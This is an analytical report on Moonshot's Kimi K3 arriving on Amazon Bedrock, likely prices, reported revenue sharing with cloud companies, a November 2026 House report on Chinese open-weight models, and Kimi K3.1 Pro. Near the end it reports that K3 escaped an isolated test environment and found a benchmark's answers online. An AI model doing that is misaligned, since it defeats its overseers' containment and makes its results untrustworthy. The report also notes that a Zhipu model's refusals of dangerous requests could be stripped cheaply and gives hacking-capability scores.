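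Amazon took much longer to add K3 than K2.5. Moonshot launched K2.5 on 27 January, according to AWS's model card for Kimi K2.5, and Amazon had it on Bedrock two weeks later. K3 took seven to eight weeks from the day Moonshot published the weights. Negotiations over the new licence could explain the delay, but it may have had other causes. On 12 August Bedrock also lacked the newest models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu, according to the *AWS Deployment Reference*. Amazon was slow to add even DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which it could host without an agreement.

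### What K3 probably cost on Bedrock

The roundup did not include a price or a list of regions. AWS's mid-August price list, *Amazon Bedrock*, predates the launch and covers only two Kimi models, K2 Thinking and K2.5. It also shows how Amazon priced other developers' models, which gives a reasonable range for K3.

In its American regions, Amazon charged $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for K2 Thinking, the same as Microsoft. K2.5 cost 20% more in Mumbai, Tokyo and São Paulo than in the United States. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Amazon charged $5.50 and $33, which is 10% above OpenAI's standard price. AWS said this matched what OpenAI charges customers who want their data to stay in one region. In one unconfirmed listing, K3's prices on Azure were also 10% above Moonshot's.

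The table applies these patterns to K3, starting from Moonshot's list price of $3 and $15. The last column is the insurer's daily bill for 20 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens.

| If Amazon priced K3 | Input per million | Output per million | Insurer's daily bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as Moonshot | $3.00 | $15.00 | $210 |
| 10% higher, like GPT-5.6 Sol | $3.30 | $16.50 | $231 |
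| 20% higher, like K2.5 in Tokyo | $3.60 | $18.00 | $252 |
| At half Moonshot's price, for work that can wait | $1.50 | $7.50 | $105 |
| 75% higher, for the fastest answers | $5.25 | $26.25 | $367.50 |

The last two rows use Amazon's discount for slower service and premium for faster service on earlier Kimi models, though it may not have offered both for K3. At any of these prices, K3 would cost the insurer less than GPT-5.6 Sol on Bedrock, which would cost $440 a day for the same number of tokens. But K2.5 would cost only $42 a day, so K3's summaries would have to be much better to justify switching from the older model.

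K3 was the first open-weight model on Bedrock with explicit prompt caching, which lets a customer mark part of a request for Amazon to store and reuse. This particularly affects the price of programming work, where an assistant may send the same code with many requests. Without caching, sending 200,000 tokens of code with each of 50 requests uses 10 million input tokens, which cost $30 at Moonshot's list price.

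With caching, the customer pays once to store the code and a much lower price each time the model reuses it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Amazon charged 25% more than the normal input price for storing text and 10% of the normal price for reusing it. At the same ratios, K3 would cost:

200,000 tokens stored × $3.75 per million = $0.75

49 × 200,000 tokens reused × $0.30 per million = $2.94

The total is $3.69, a saving of 88%, if the stored copy does not expire between requests. Moonshot already offered cheap cached input on its own API, so without this feature, programming with K3 on Bedrock would have been very expensive by comparison.

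### Data and safety terms

Under Amazon's general promise not to share Bedrock customers' content with model developers, Moonshot would not receive the insurer's letters. AWS made the same promise in a post about models from MiniMax, another Chinese developer. HKU SPACE republished the post as *Run MiniMax models on Amazon Bedrock*.

AWS did not announce different terms for K3. In July, it had told customers about such a difference between two other models: Claude Opus 5 came with zero data retention by default, unlike Claude Fable 5. If Moonshot had won access to customers' prompts in the talks, AWS would have had to tell customers, and K3's short entry would have been an obvious place to do it. Moonshot therefore probably got no such access, though it may still receive sales figures.

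Amazon's software store, AWS Marketplace, is a separate case. Moonshot was selling its own official API there, according to *对话Kimi B端负责人黄震昕*, an interview published on 3 July (智东西, 2026). An insurer that bought Kimi through the Marketplace could still pay through Amazon, but its letters would go to Moonshot. The two services could look much the same to a purchasing department, so the insurer would have to check which one it was buying.

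IT168 had reported in July that Amazon's Guardrails safety filters would apply to Kimi automatically. When it launched K3, AWS did not publish results from tests for hidden triggers or political bias, so customers worried about either would have to run their own.

### Evidence of an agreement with Moonshot

Amazon almost certainly had an agreement with Moonshot by the time it launched K3. The K3 licence requires one, and Amazon would have little reason to risk a copyright claim over one entry in a large catalogue.

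AWS's documentation supports this. On its model card for K2.5, AWS notes that access through Bedrock counts as access through "Certified Inference Partners". Moonshot uses that term in the K3 licence for hosts it has approved, but did not use it in the Kimi K2 licence. AWS also mentions a policy for models launched before 7 September 2026, so it must have updated the card at about the time of the K3 launch or later. The note concerns K2.5, but it would be strange for Moonshot to approve Bedrock for the older model and not for K3.

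Approved status also helps Amazon's customers. Suppose a software company earns $30 million a month from a coding assistant built on K3. The licence would require it to display the name Kimi K3 prominently if it ran the model itself, but not if it bought the tokens from an approved host.

Instead of sharing revenue, Amazon could have agreed to pay Moonshot a fixed annual fee or to charge it less for the AWS data centres it already rented. If Moonshot spent $20 million a year with AWS, for example, a 15% discount would be worth $3 million, as much as a 30% share of $10 million in K3 sales. A discount would also suit Moonshot because it was short of computing power.

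### The reports that revenue sharing had begun

TMTPost published its report at 14:25 Beijing time on 21 September, and Yicai published 吕's item 11 minutes later. Both reported that Amazon had added K3 to Bedrock and that the rumoured revenue sharing between Kimi and overseas cloud companies had "formally" taken effect. They also said Moonshot was pursuing such arrangements with several overseas clouds, which would list Kimi models and pay Moonshot a share of the income based on customer usage.

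Neither outlet named a source or quoted anyone from AWS or Moonshot. Yicai wrote that it had "learned" of the arrangement, and TMTPost used a similar phrase. The two reports share nearly identical sentences, so they probably came from the same statement or briefing, and the second adds little support to the first. The most likely source is Moonshot, which was preparing to list in Hong Kong and would benefit from good news about foreign revenue. That would make the reports better informed but less independent.

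The outlets may also have inferred part of the story. People who followed Moonshot knew about the August talks, and could easily have concluded from K3's appearance on Bedrock that the deal had gone through. The launch is weak evidence of that, because Moonshot and Amazon had been planning to put newer Kimi models on Bedrock before the K3 licence existed. Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, told 智东西 at the start of July that the company was working on it. Kimi would run on Amazon's computing power and serve Amazon's customers, and Huang hoped the partnership would speed up Moonshot's revenue growth.

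Still, it is more likely than not that Amazon agreed to pay Moonshot something for K3. Moonshot had written the licence so that large hosts would have to negotiate, DigitalOcean had confirmed a commercial agreement, and Reuters had reported similar deals with other small clouds.

Nobody has published the revenue-share rate. The only figure in circulation was the "up to 30%" from August, which was Moonshot's request. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) described it as in line with the terms Moonshot had outlined to its major customers. Yicai and TMTPost gave no figure, and neither AWS nor Moonshot has confirmed any revenue share.

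The reports also leave the basis of payment unclear. Reuters described the payment as a percentage of revenue, while the Chinese outlets described sharing based on usage, which could mean a fixed fee per token. But the Chinese word both outlets used, 分成, normally means dividing income, so they may have meant that Amazon calculates Moonshot's percentage from customers' metered use.

### The Alibaba Cloud arrangement

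Both outlets reported that K3 was also available on Bailian, Alibaba Cloud's service for selling access to AI models, and that the two companies had reached a similar arrangement. They cited official information from Bailian, a better source than either gave for Amazon, but it is unclear whether that information covered the payment or only K3's availability. Neither outlet gave a rate or a date for the arrangement, though TMTPost wrote that K3 had been on Bailian before the Bedrock launch.

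Alibaba Cloud would need an agreement with Moonshot for the same reason as Amazon, but its terms would be a poor guide to Amazon's because Alibaba had two reasons to be generous that Amazon lacked. Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot, so it benefits if its payments make Moonshot more valuable. It was also planning to ask major users of its own Qwen3.8-Max model for a share of revenue, so it could hardly object in principle to another developer doing the same.

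### Google

Unlike Yicai, TMTPost called the arrangement the first time a Chinese developer had supplied models to the world's three largest cloud companies in return for a share of revenue. Those companies would be Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but TMTPost did not name Microsoft or Google, and it described the overseas deals in the same sentence as still in progress.

Google had not announced a managed version of K3 by 9 September, 12 days before TMTPost's report, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The notes are fairly good evidence because Google records new managed models there, including xAI's Grok 4.6 on 21 August and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. They do not include the July instructions for running K3 on rented machines, so they do not cover every way to use a model on Google Cloud.

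On 24 August, two days before Reuters reported the talks, Google did add a Chinese competitor to K3, a preview of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 that Google managed itself. Google Cloud recommended the model for long programming and agent tasks. Like K3, it can take in a million tokens at once. At its July list price, GLM-5.2 would cost the insurer $72 a day, about a third of K3's price. Based on the July ratings for tasks from real occupations, though, a judge comparing the two would prefer K3's answer about 73% of the time.

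Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so Google was willing to host a model from a blacklisted Chinese company. Something else must explain why it had no managed K3 in early September. Google may have objected to Moonshot's terms, lacked spare chips for such a large model, or needed more time.

Google was also due to switch off its managed Kimi K2 Thinking on 21 October. Unless it added a newer Kimi model by then, customers who had paid for K2 Thinking by the token would have to rent machines to run Kimi or choose another developer's model. It is not established whether Google began selling K3 itself later in the autumn. The July service relied on rented machines and produced no token revenue to share, so it could not support TMTPost's claim about revenue sharing.

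### Microsoft

In Microsoft's last documented arrangement, from July, Fireworks ran K3 and Microsoft billed Azure customers for it. Yicai did not mention Microsoft, and no announcement confirms that Microsoft replaced Fireworks' service with its own between September and December.

Such a change would matter to customers, because Microsoft's usual promises about where it processes data would then cover K3.

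Microsoft probably had less reason than Amazon to hurry, because Azure customers could already buy K3 by the token. If Fireworks shares its K3 revenue with Moonshot, TMTPost's claim would be partly true for Azure, but there is no evidence that TMTPost meant this.

The table gives the most direct service documented on each cloud, with Alibaba Cloud for comparison.

| Cloud | Service | Who runs K3 | Start date | Revenue share |
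|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Bedrock | Amazon | Week before 21 September | Reported, rate unknown |
| Microsoft Azure | Foundry, through Fireworks | Fireworks | About 30 July | Unknown |
| Google Cloud | Deployment on rented machines | The customer | 27 July | Unknown |
| Alibaba Cloud | Bailian | Alibaba Cloud, presumably | Before 21 September | Reported, rate unknown |

### First responses to the launch

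Little was said publicly about the Bedrock launch in the days that followed. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and members of Congress are not known to have commented on it, and no large customer is known to have announced a move to K3 on Bedrock. This is a little surprising, because Amazon launched the model less than two weeks after three American security agencies accused Moonshot of building it partly on data taken from Claude.

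The way Amazon announced K3 may have helped limit controversy. Amazon included it in a weekly list, and another Chinese model was unremarkable because Bedrock had carried them since March 2025. A payment from Amazon to Moonshot would have been much more controversial, but the only reports of one were two short items in Chinese that named no source.

Investors had no easy way to react either, because Moonshot had no public share price and the sums were tiny for Amazon. Even $700 million of K3 sales a year, the figure used earlier for all three clouds together, would equal 0.35% of the $200 billion Amazon planned to spend on capital projects in 2026.

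## October to December 2026: Congress reports and the question of a ban

On 20 November 2026, two months after Amazon began selling K3, two House committees published a 50-page report on Chinese open-weight models. The committees argued that China was using cheap models to make American businesses dependent on it and had begun to charge for them. By then Moonshot had released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and was still planning to list its shares.

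### The investigation from April to November

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China opened a joint investigation on 29 April. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, first wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. Anysphere had reportedly built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's. Airbnb had said it used Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) quotes the letter to Airbnb, in which the chairmen wrote that such companies were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state".

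The chairmen sounded more sympathetic when they wrote to DoorDash in July. They accepted that businesses chose Chinese models for their ability, low cost and flexibility, and to avoid depending on a few American suppliers. They wanted "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). They also asked whether the United States had an adequate plan for its own open-weight models.

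The November report combines the two tones. Its press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), says in its headline that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to Chinese models. The report's recommendations are closer in tone to the July letter.

### What the three companies told investigators

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one.

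DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. That threshold is low, since the insurer with 10,000 claim letters a day would spend that much in 24 days at K3's list price. DoorDash said it could stop using most of the models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

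Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name. The public learned that it was based on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer worked it out, IANS reported.

### The five findings

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the title of the report, "Beijing's AI Playbook", and many of the figures behind its findings:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models.
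2. Businesses choose them for cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no competitive alternative. The best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.
3. Much of China's progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. American companies also reportedly earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese labs.
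4. China publishes open weights as a deliberate strategy to increase dependence, and "the monetization phase has begun".
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

On distillation, the committees cited the September advisory from three security agencies, so the third finding is not independent confirmation that Moonshot copied Claude.

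The most striking evidence for the fifth finding concerns Zhipu's newest open-weight model. An American developer reported that it could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability. Someone could cut the share of dangerous requests the Zhipu model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Like the government tests of K3's hacking skills, this evidence is more an argument against publishing weights than against hosting them.

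The committees also found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek's model, and a separate military project that called for models from four Chinese developers. They noted that major American companies used some of the same model families. The tender is good evidence that the Chinese military finds DeepSeek useful, but weak evidence about whether a copy on an American company's servers is dangerous.

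### "The monetization phase has begun"

The fourth finding bears on Moonshot's cloud deals. In the foreword to the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen wrote that Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, which let them charge prices that American developers struggled to match. The chairmen added that "the commercial terms are shifting" as more businesses adopted the models, and that new licences required some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

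That passage does not name Moonshot, but its description closely matches the change from the Kimi K2 licence to the K3 licence. The change was not industry-wide, since DeepSeek, Tencent and StepFun still let large clouds host their main open models without paying.

There is less evidence that Moonshot had received much money. Nobody has published what any host pays it, and two of the committees' three examples had involved no payment.

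The claim of a deliberate national strategy is harder to assess. The chairmen cited an instruction from China's cabinet, the State Council, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also cited researchers at a state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These quotations are fair evidence that Beijing wants Chinese models to spread and that some people there see dependence as a benefit, but they do not connect Beijing to Moonshot's licence. Moonshot had ordinary reasons to charge, including a shortage of chips and a planned listing, and many start-ups without state backing give a product away and charge for it later. If Beijing's only aim were to spread Chinese models as widely as possible, it would presumably prefer DeepSeek's terms, since a fee gives hosts a reason to promote other models.

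Airbnb's figures give an idea of what paying would mean. Suppose Airbnb moved its 250,000 daily summaries to K3 on Bedrock at Moonshot's list price, and each case was as long as one of the insurer's letters:

250,000 cases × $0.021 = $5,250 a day

30% of $5,250 = $1,575 a day, or about $575,000 a year

Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing under its present arrangement. It could keep that arrangement because, as IANS pointed out, new terms for later versions do not stop a company from using a model it has already downloaded. Airbnb may be able to summarise support calls with the same model for years. Anysphere competes on how well its tool writes code, so it would need a newer version, and have to accept the new terms, much sooner.

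### The comparison with Huawei and DJI

The chairmen's main historical argument is that the United States has twice reacted too late to cheap Chinese technology. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. DJI's drones became common among police departments, farmers and power companies before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

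The economics are similar because each customer saves money, while any damage to national security falls mostly on other people. But the Huawei programme was expensive because workers had to climb towers to replace equipment, whereas replacing a model means changing software and testing the result. DoorDash's evidence supports this, since most of its uses needed almost no time to switch and the hardest needed six months. That estimate came from a company with many engineers, though, and a small business might take longer.

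Network equipment also needs updates and repairs, which give its manufacturer a way in for as long as it is installed, whereas Moonshot has no connection to a copy of K3 on Amazon's machines. The committees accepted that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. The model itself could still be harmful, for example by writing code that is insecure only in certain situations.

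The chairmen answered the point about replacement by writing that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Tracing those copies is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment", they wrote. With Composer 2, for example, a bank whose programmers used Cursor could have told an auditor in good faith that it had no Chinese AI.

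A Chinese model is probably cheaper to replace than a Huawei antenna but harder to find. The comparison with Huawei therefore supports disclosure more than a ban on hosting, because Amazon knows which customers call K3 on Bedrock, while nobody has a list of the private copies.

### What the committees recommended

The report's 12 recommendations include an American programme to develop open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and systematic government testing of Chinese models. The committees also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. If the insurer bought claims software built on an adapted version of K3, K3 would be on the list.

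The strictest proposals would bar Chinese models from federal systems, from work on federal contracts and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny reported that the federal bar would have a narrow waiver process. None of these proposals would stop Amazon from selling K3 to an ordinary insurer.

A contracting rule could still have wide effects. Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* cites a July CNBC report that SpaceX was going to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX is a large federal contractor, so under the proposed rule its engineers could not use Composer 2 to write software for a NASA mission, though they could use it for a purely commercial product. Many contractors would probably find it easier to drop Chinese models than to keep two sets of tools.

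Congress could also go further than the report. Its 2018 law on Huawei equipment stopped agencies from contracting with companies that used the equipment as an essential part of any system, even if the system had nothing to do with their government work. If a similar rule for AI counted hosting a model for customers as using it, Amazon might have to choose between K3 and its government contracts, and it would readily choose the contracts.

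### Replies to the report

Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash did not immediately respond to Smalley's questions for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, welcomed the report. He told Smalley that companies and utilities always ignore security problems in pursuit of lower initial costs. DoorDash seems to be a partial exception, since it kept track of its Chinese models and knew how long they would take to replace.

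Most arguments against restrictions predate the report. In July, the *Washington Examiner*'s *China blows past America on AI* (2026) opposed a ban and described Silicon Valley as overwhelmingly against the proposals then under discussion. The start-ups that appealed to the White House argued that blocking foreign open models would unfairly reward the largest American developers, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. The report's second finding, that American developers offer nothing comparable, partly supports their argument.

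Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that the government could restrict what its agencies and contractors use, but that an outright ban was "ultimately impossible" because anyone can download the weights. He said a ban might also raise free-speech problems under the First Amendment. The ability to download the weights would do little to undermine a ban on sales through Bedrock, though a court might still have to decide whether such a ban was lawful.

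China's state press had dismissed the investigation before it finished. On 2 August, Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who called the letter politically driven and warned it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is reasonable, and the July letter had listed lower costs among the reasons for using Chinese models.

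No Democrat or other member of the two committees is known to have issued a dissenting report. This is weak evidence that members agreed with the report, because the chairmen issued it in their own names and members did not have to take a position on it.

### The legal position in early December

Neither the Commerce Department nor the Treasury is known to have put Moonshot on the Entity List or the sanctions list by early December 2026, more than four months after Bessent threatened both listings. Without a listing, Amazon could lawfully host K3 and pay Moonshot for it. Both lists are public and can change any day, so a careful company would check them before each payment.

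CNBC reported in July that American companies were free to use Chinese models, although some government departments had banned their own staff from using DeepSeek and other Chinese models. No known federal law has changed this since.

Two bills come closest to addressing the matter. One is Representative Bill Huizenga's H.R. 8283, which targets foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models through fraud. PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models* calls it the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and says the House is advancing it. Moonshot might argue that answers Anthropic sells to the public are not trade secrets, but a law specifically about distillation might remove that defence.

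In early September, Congress was also advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). As described, neither bill directly prohibits cloud companies from hosting Chinese models.

| Measure | Last reported stage | Likely effect on a cloud company selling K3 |
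|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283, on copying American models | Introduced and advancing in the House | Could block payments if it led to sanctions on Moonshot |
| Bill promoting American open models | Advancing in early September | More competition and warnings, but no ban |
| Bar on Chinese models in federal work | Recommended on 20 November | Loss of government customers and some contractors |
| Bar in high-risk infrastructure functions | Recommended on 20 November | Loss of some customers, such as power companies |
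| AI bill of materials | Recommended on 20 November | Buyers would learn which products contain K3 |

Washington can also discourage a deal without passing a law. On 5 November TechNode ran a headline that Oracle, another American cloud company, had reportedly cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to Tencent under US pressure. That deal was more sensitive than selling a Chinese model to Americans, because it would have given a Chinese company the use of advanced chips. Still, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all depend on the government as a customer and a regulator, so a phone call from officials might be enough to dissuade them.

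### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October, about five weeks after K3 reached Bedrock. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available on Hugging Face. Like K3, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time. Moonshot improved it mainly through more reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

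According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot also reported that false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3% on its own test of factual accuracy. If that improvement holds for ordinary documents, it would matter more to the insurer than the programming score.

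K3 had attracted attention in August for getting out of an isolated test environment and finding a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, but the new model was still much better at hacking than K3. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. However, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so a determined attacker would gain little from K3.1 Pro.

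It is unclear whether any of the three clouds offered K3.1 Pro by early December. A server that can hold K3 should also hold the new model, so customers who rent machines could probably switch easily. Bedrock might take longer. Amazon added K3 to Bedrock seven to eight weeks after Moonshot published the weights, and the same delay would put K3.1 Pro there in the last days of December.

K3.1 Pro's licence terms are also not established. If Moonshot kept the K3 terms, all three clouds would again need Moonshot's agreement before using the model commercially, and any contract that covered only K3 would have to be extended. Together AI avoided this problem by signing a partnership that included Moonshot's future open models.

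Releasing models quickly helps Moonshot in one way, because a cloud company that wants a current catalogue has to stay on good terms with it. Huawei also announced that its AI systems could run K3.1 Pro, which gives Moonshot's customers outside the American clouds another source of computing power.

### Revenue and the planned listing

Moonshot is not known to have published any revenue figures since September, or to have said how much cloud companies have paid it. The most recent revenue figure is from July, when its financial adviser put annual recurring revenue at more than $200 million.

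Moonshot had still not listed its shares in late October. *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, links to a report in the Indian newspaper Mint. Citing unnamed people, Mint reported that Moonshot executives were in talks to settle a dispute with a shareholder before the planned share offering. A company normally wants to settle such disputes first because it has to tell new investors about any serious claim on its shares.

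Moonshot has no known public prospectus. A Hong Kong prospectus normally includes several years of accounts and the five largest customers' share of revenue. If Amazon sold $100 million of K3 in a year and paid Moonshot 30%, the $30 million would be about 13% of total revenue of $230 million, enough to make Amazon one of Moonshot's largest customers. Investors might still have to guess which customer was Amazon, since companies often identify large customers only by a letter.

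American action could disrupt Moonshot's offering even if it did not affect the cloud deals. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime a week before its shares were due to start trading in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale and completed it later that month without American investors. Moonshot had discussed its listing with Goldman Sachs, an American bank that could not work on the offering if the Treasury put Moonshot on its sanctions list.
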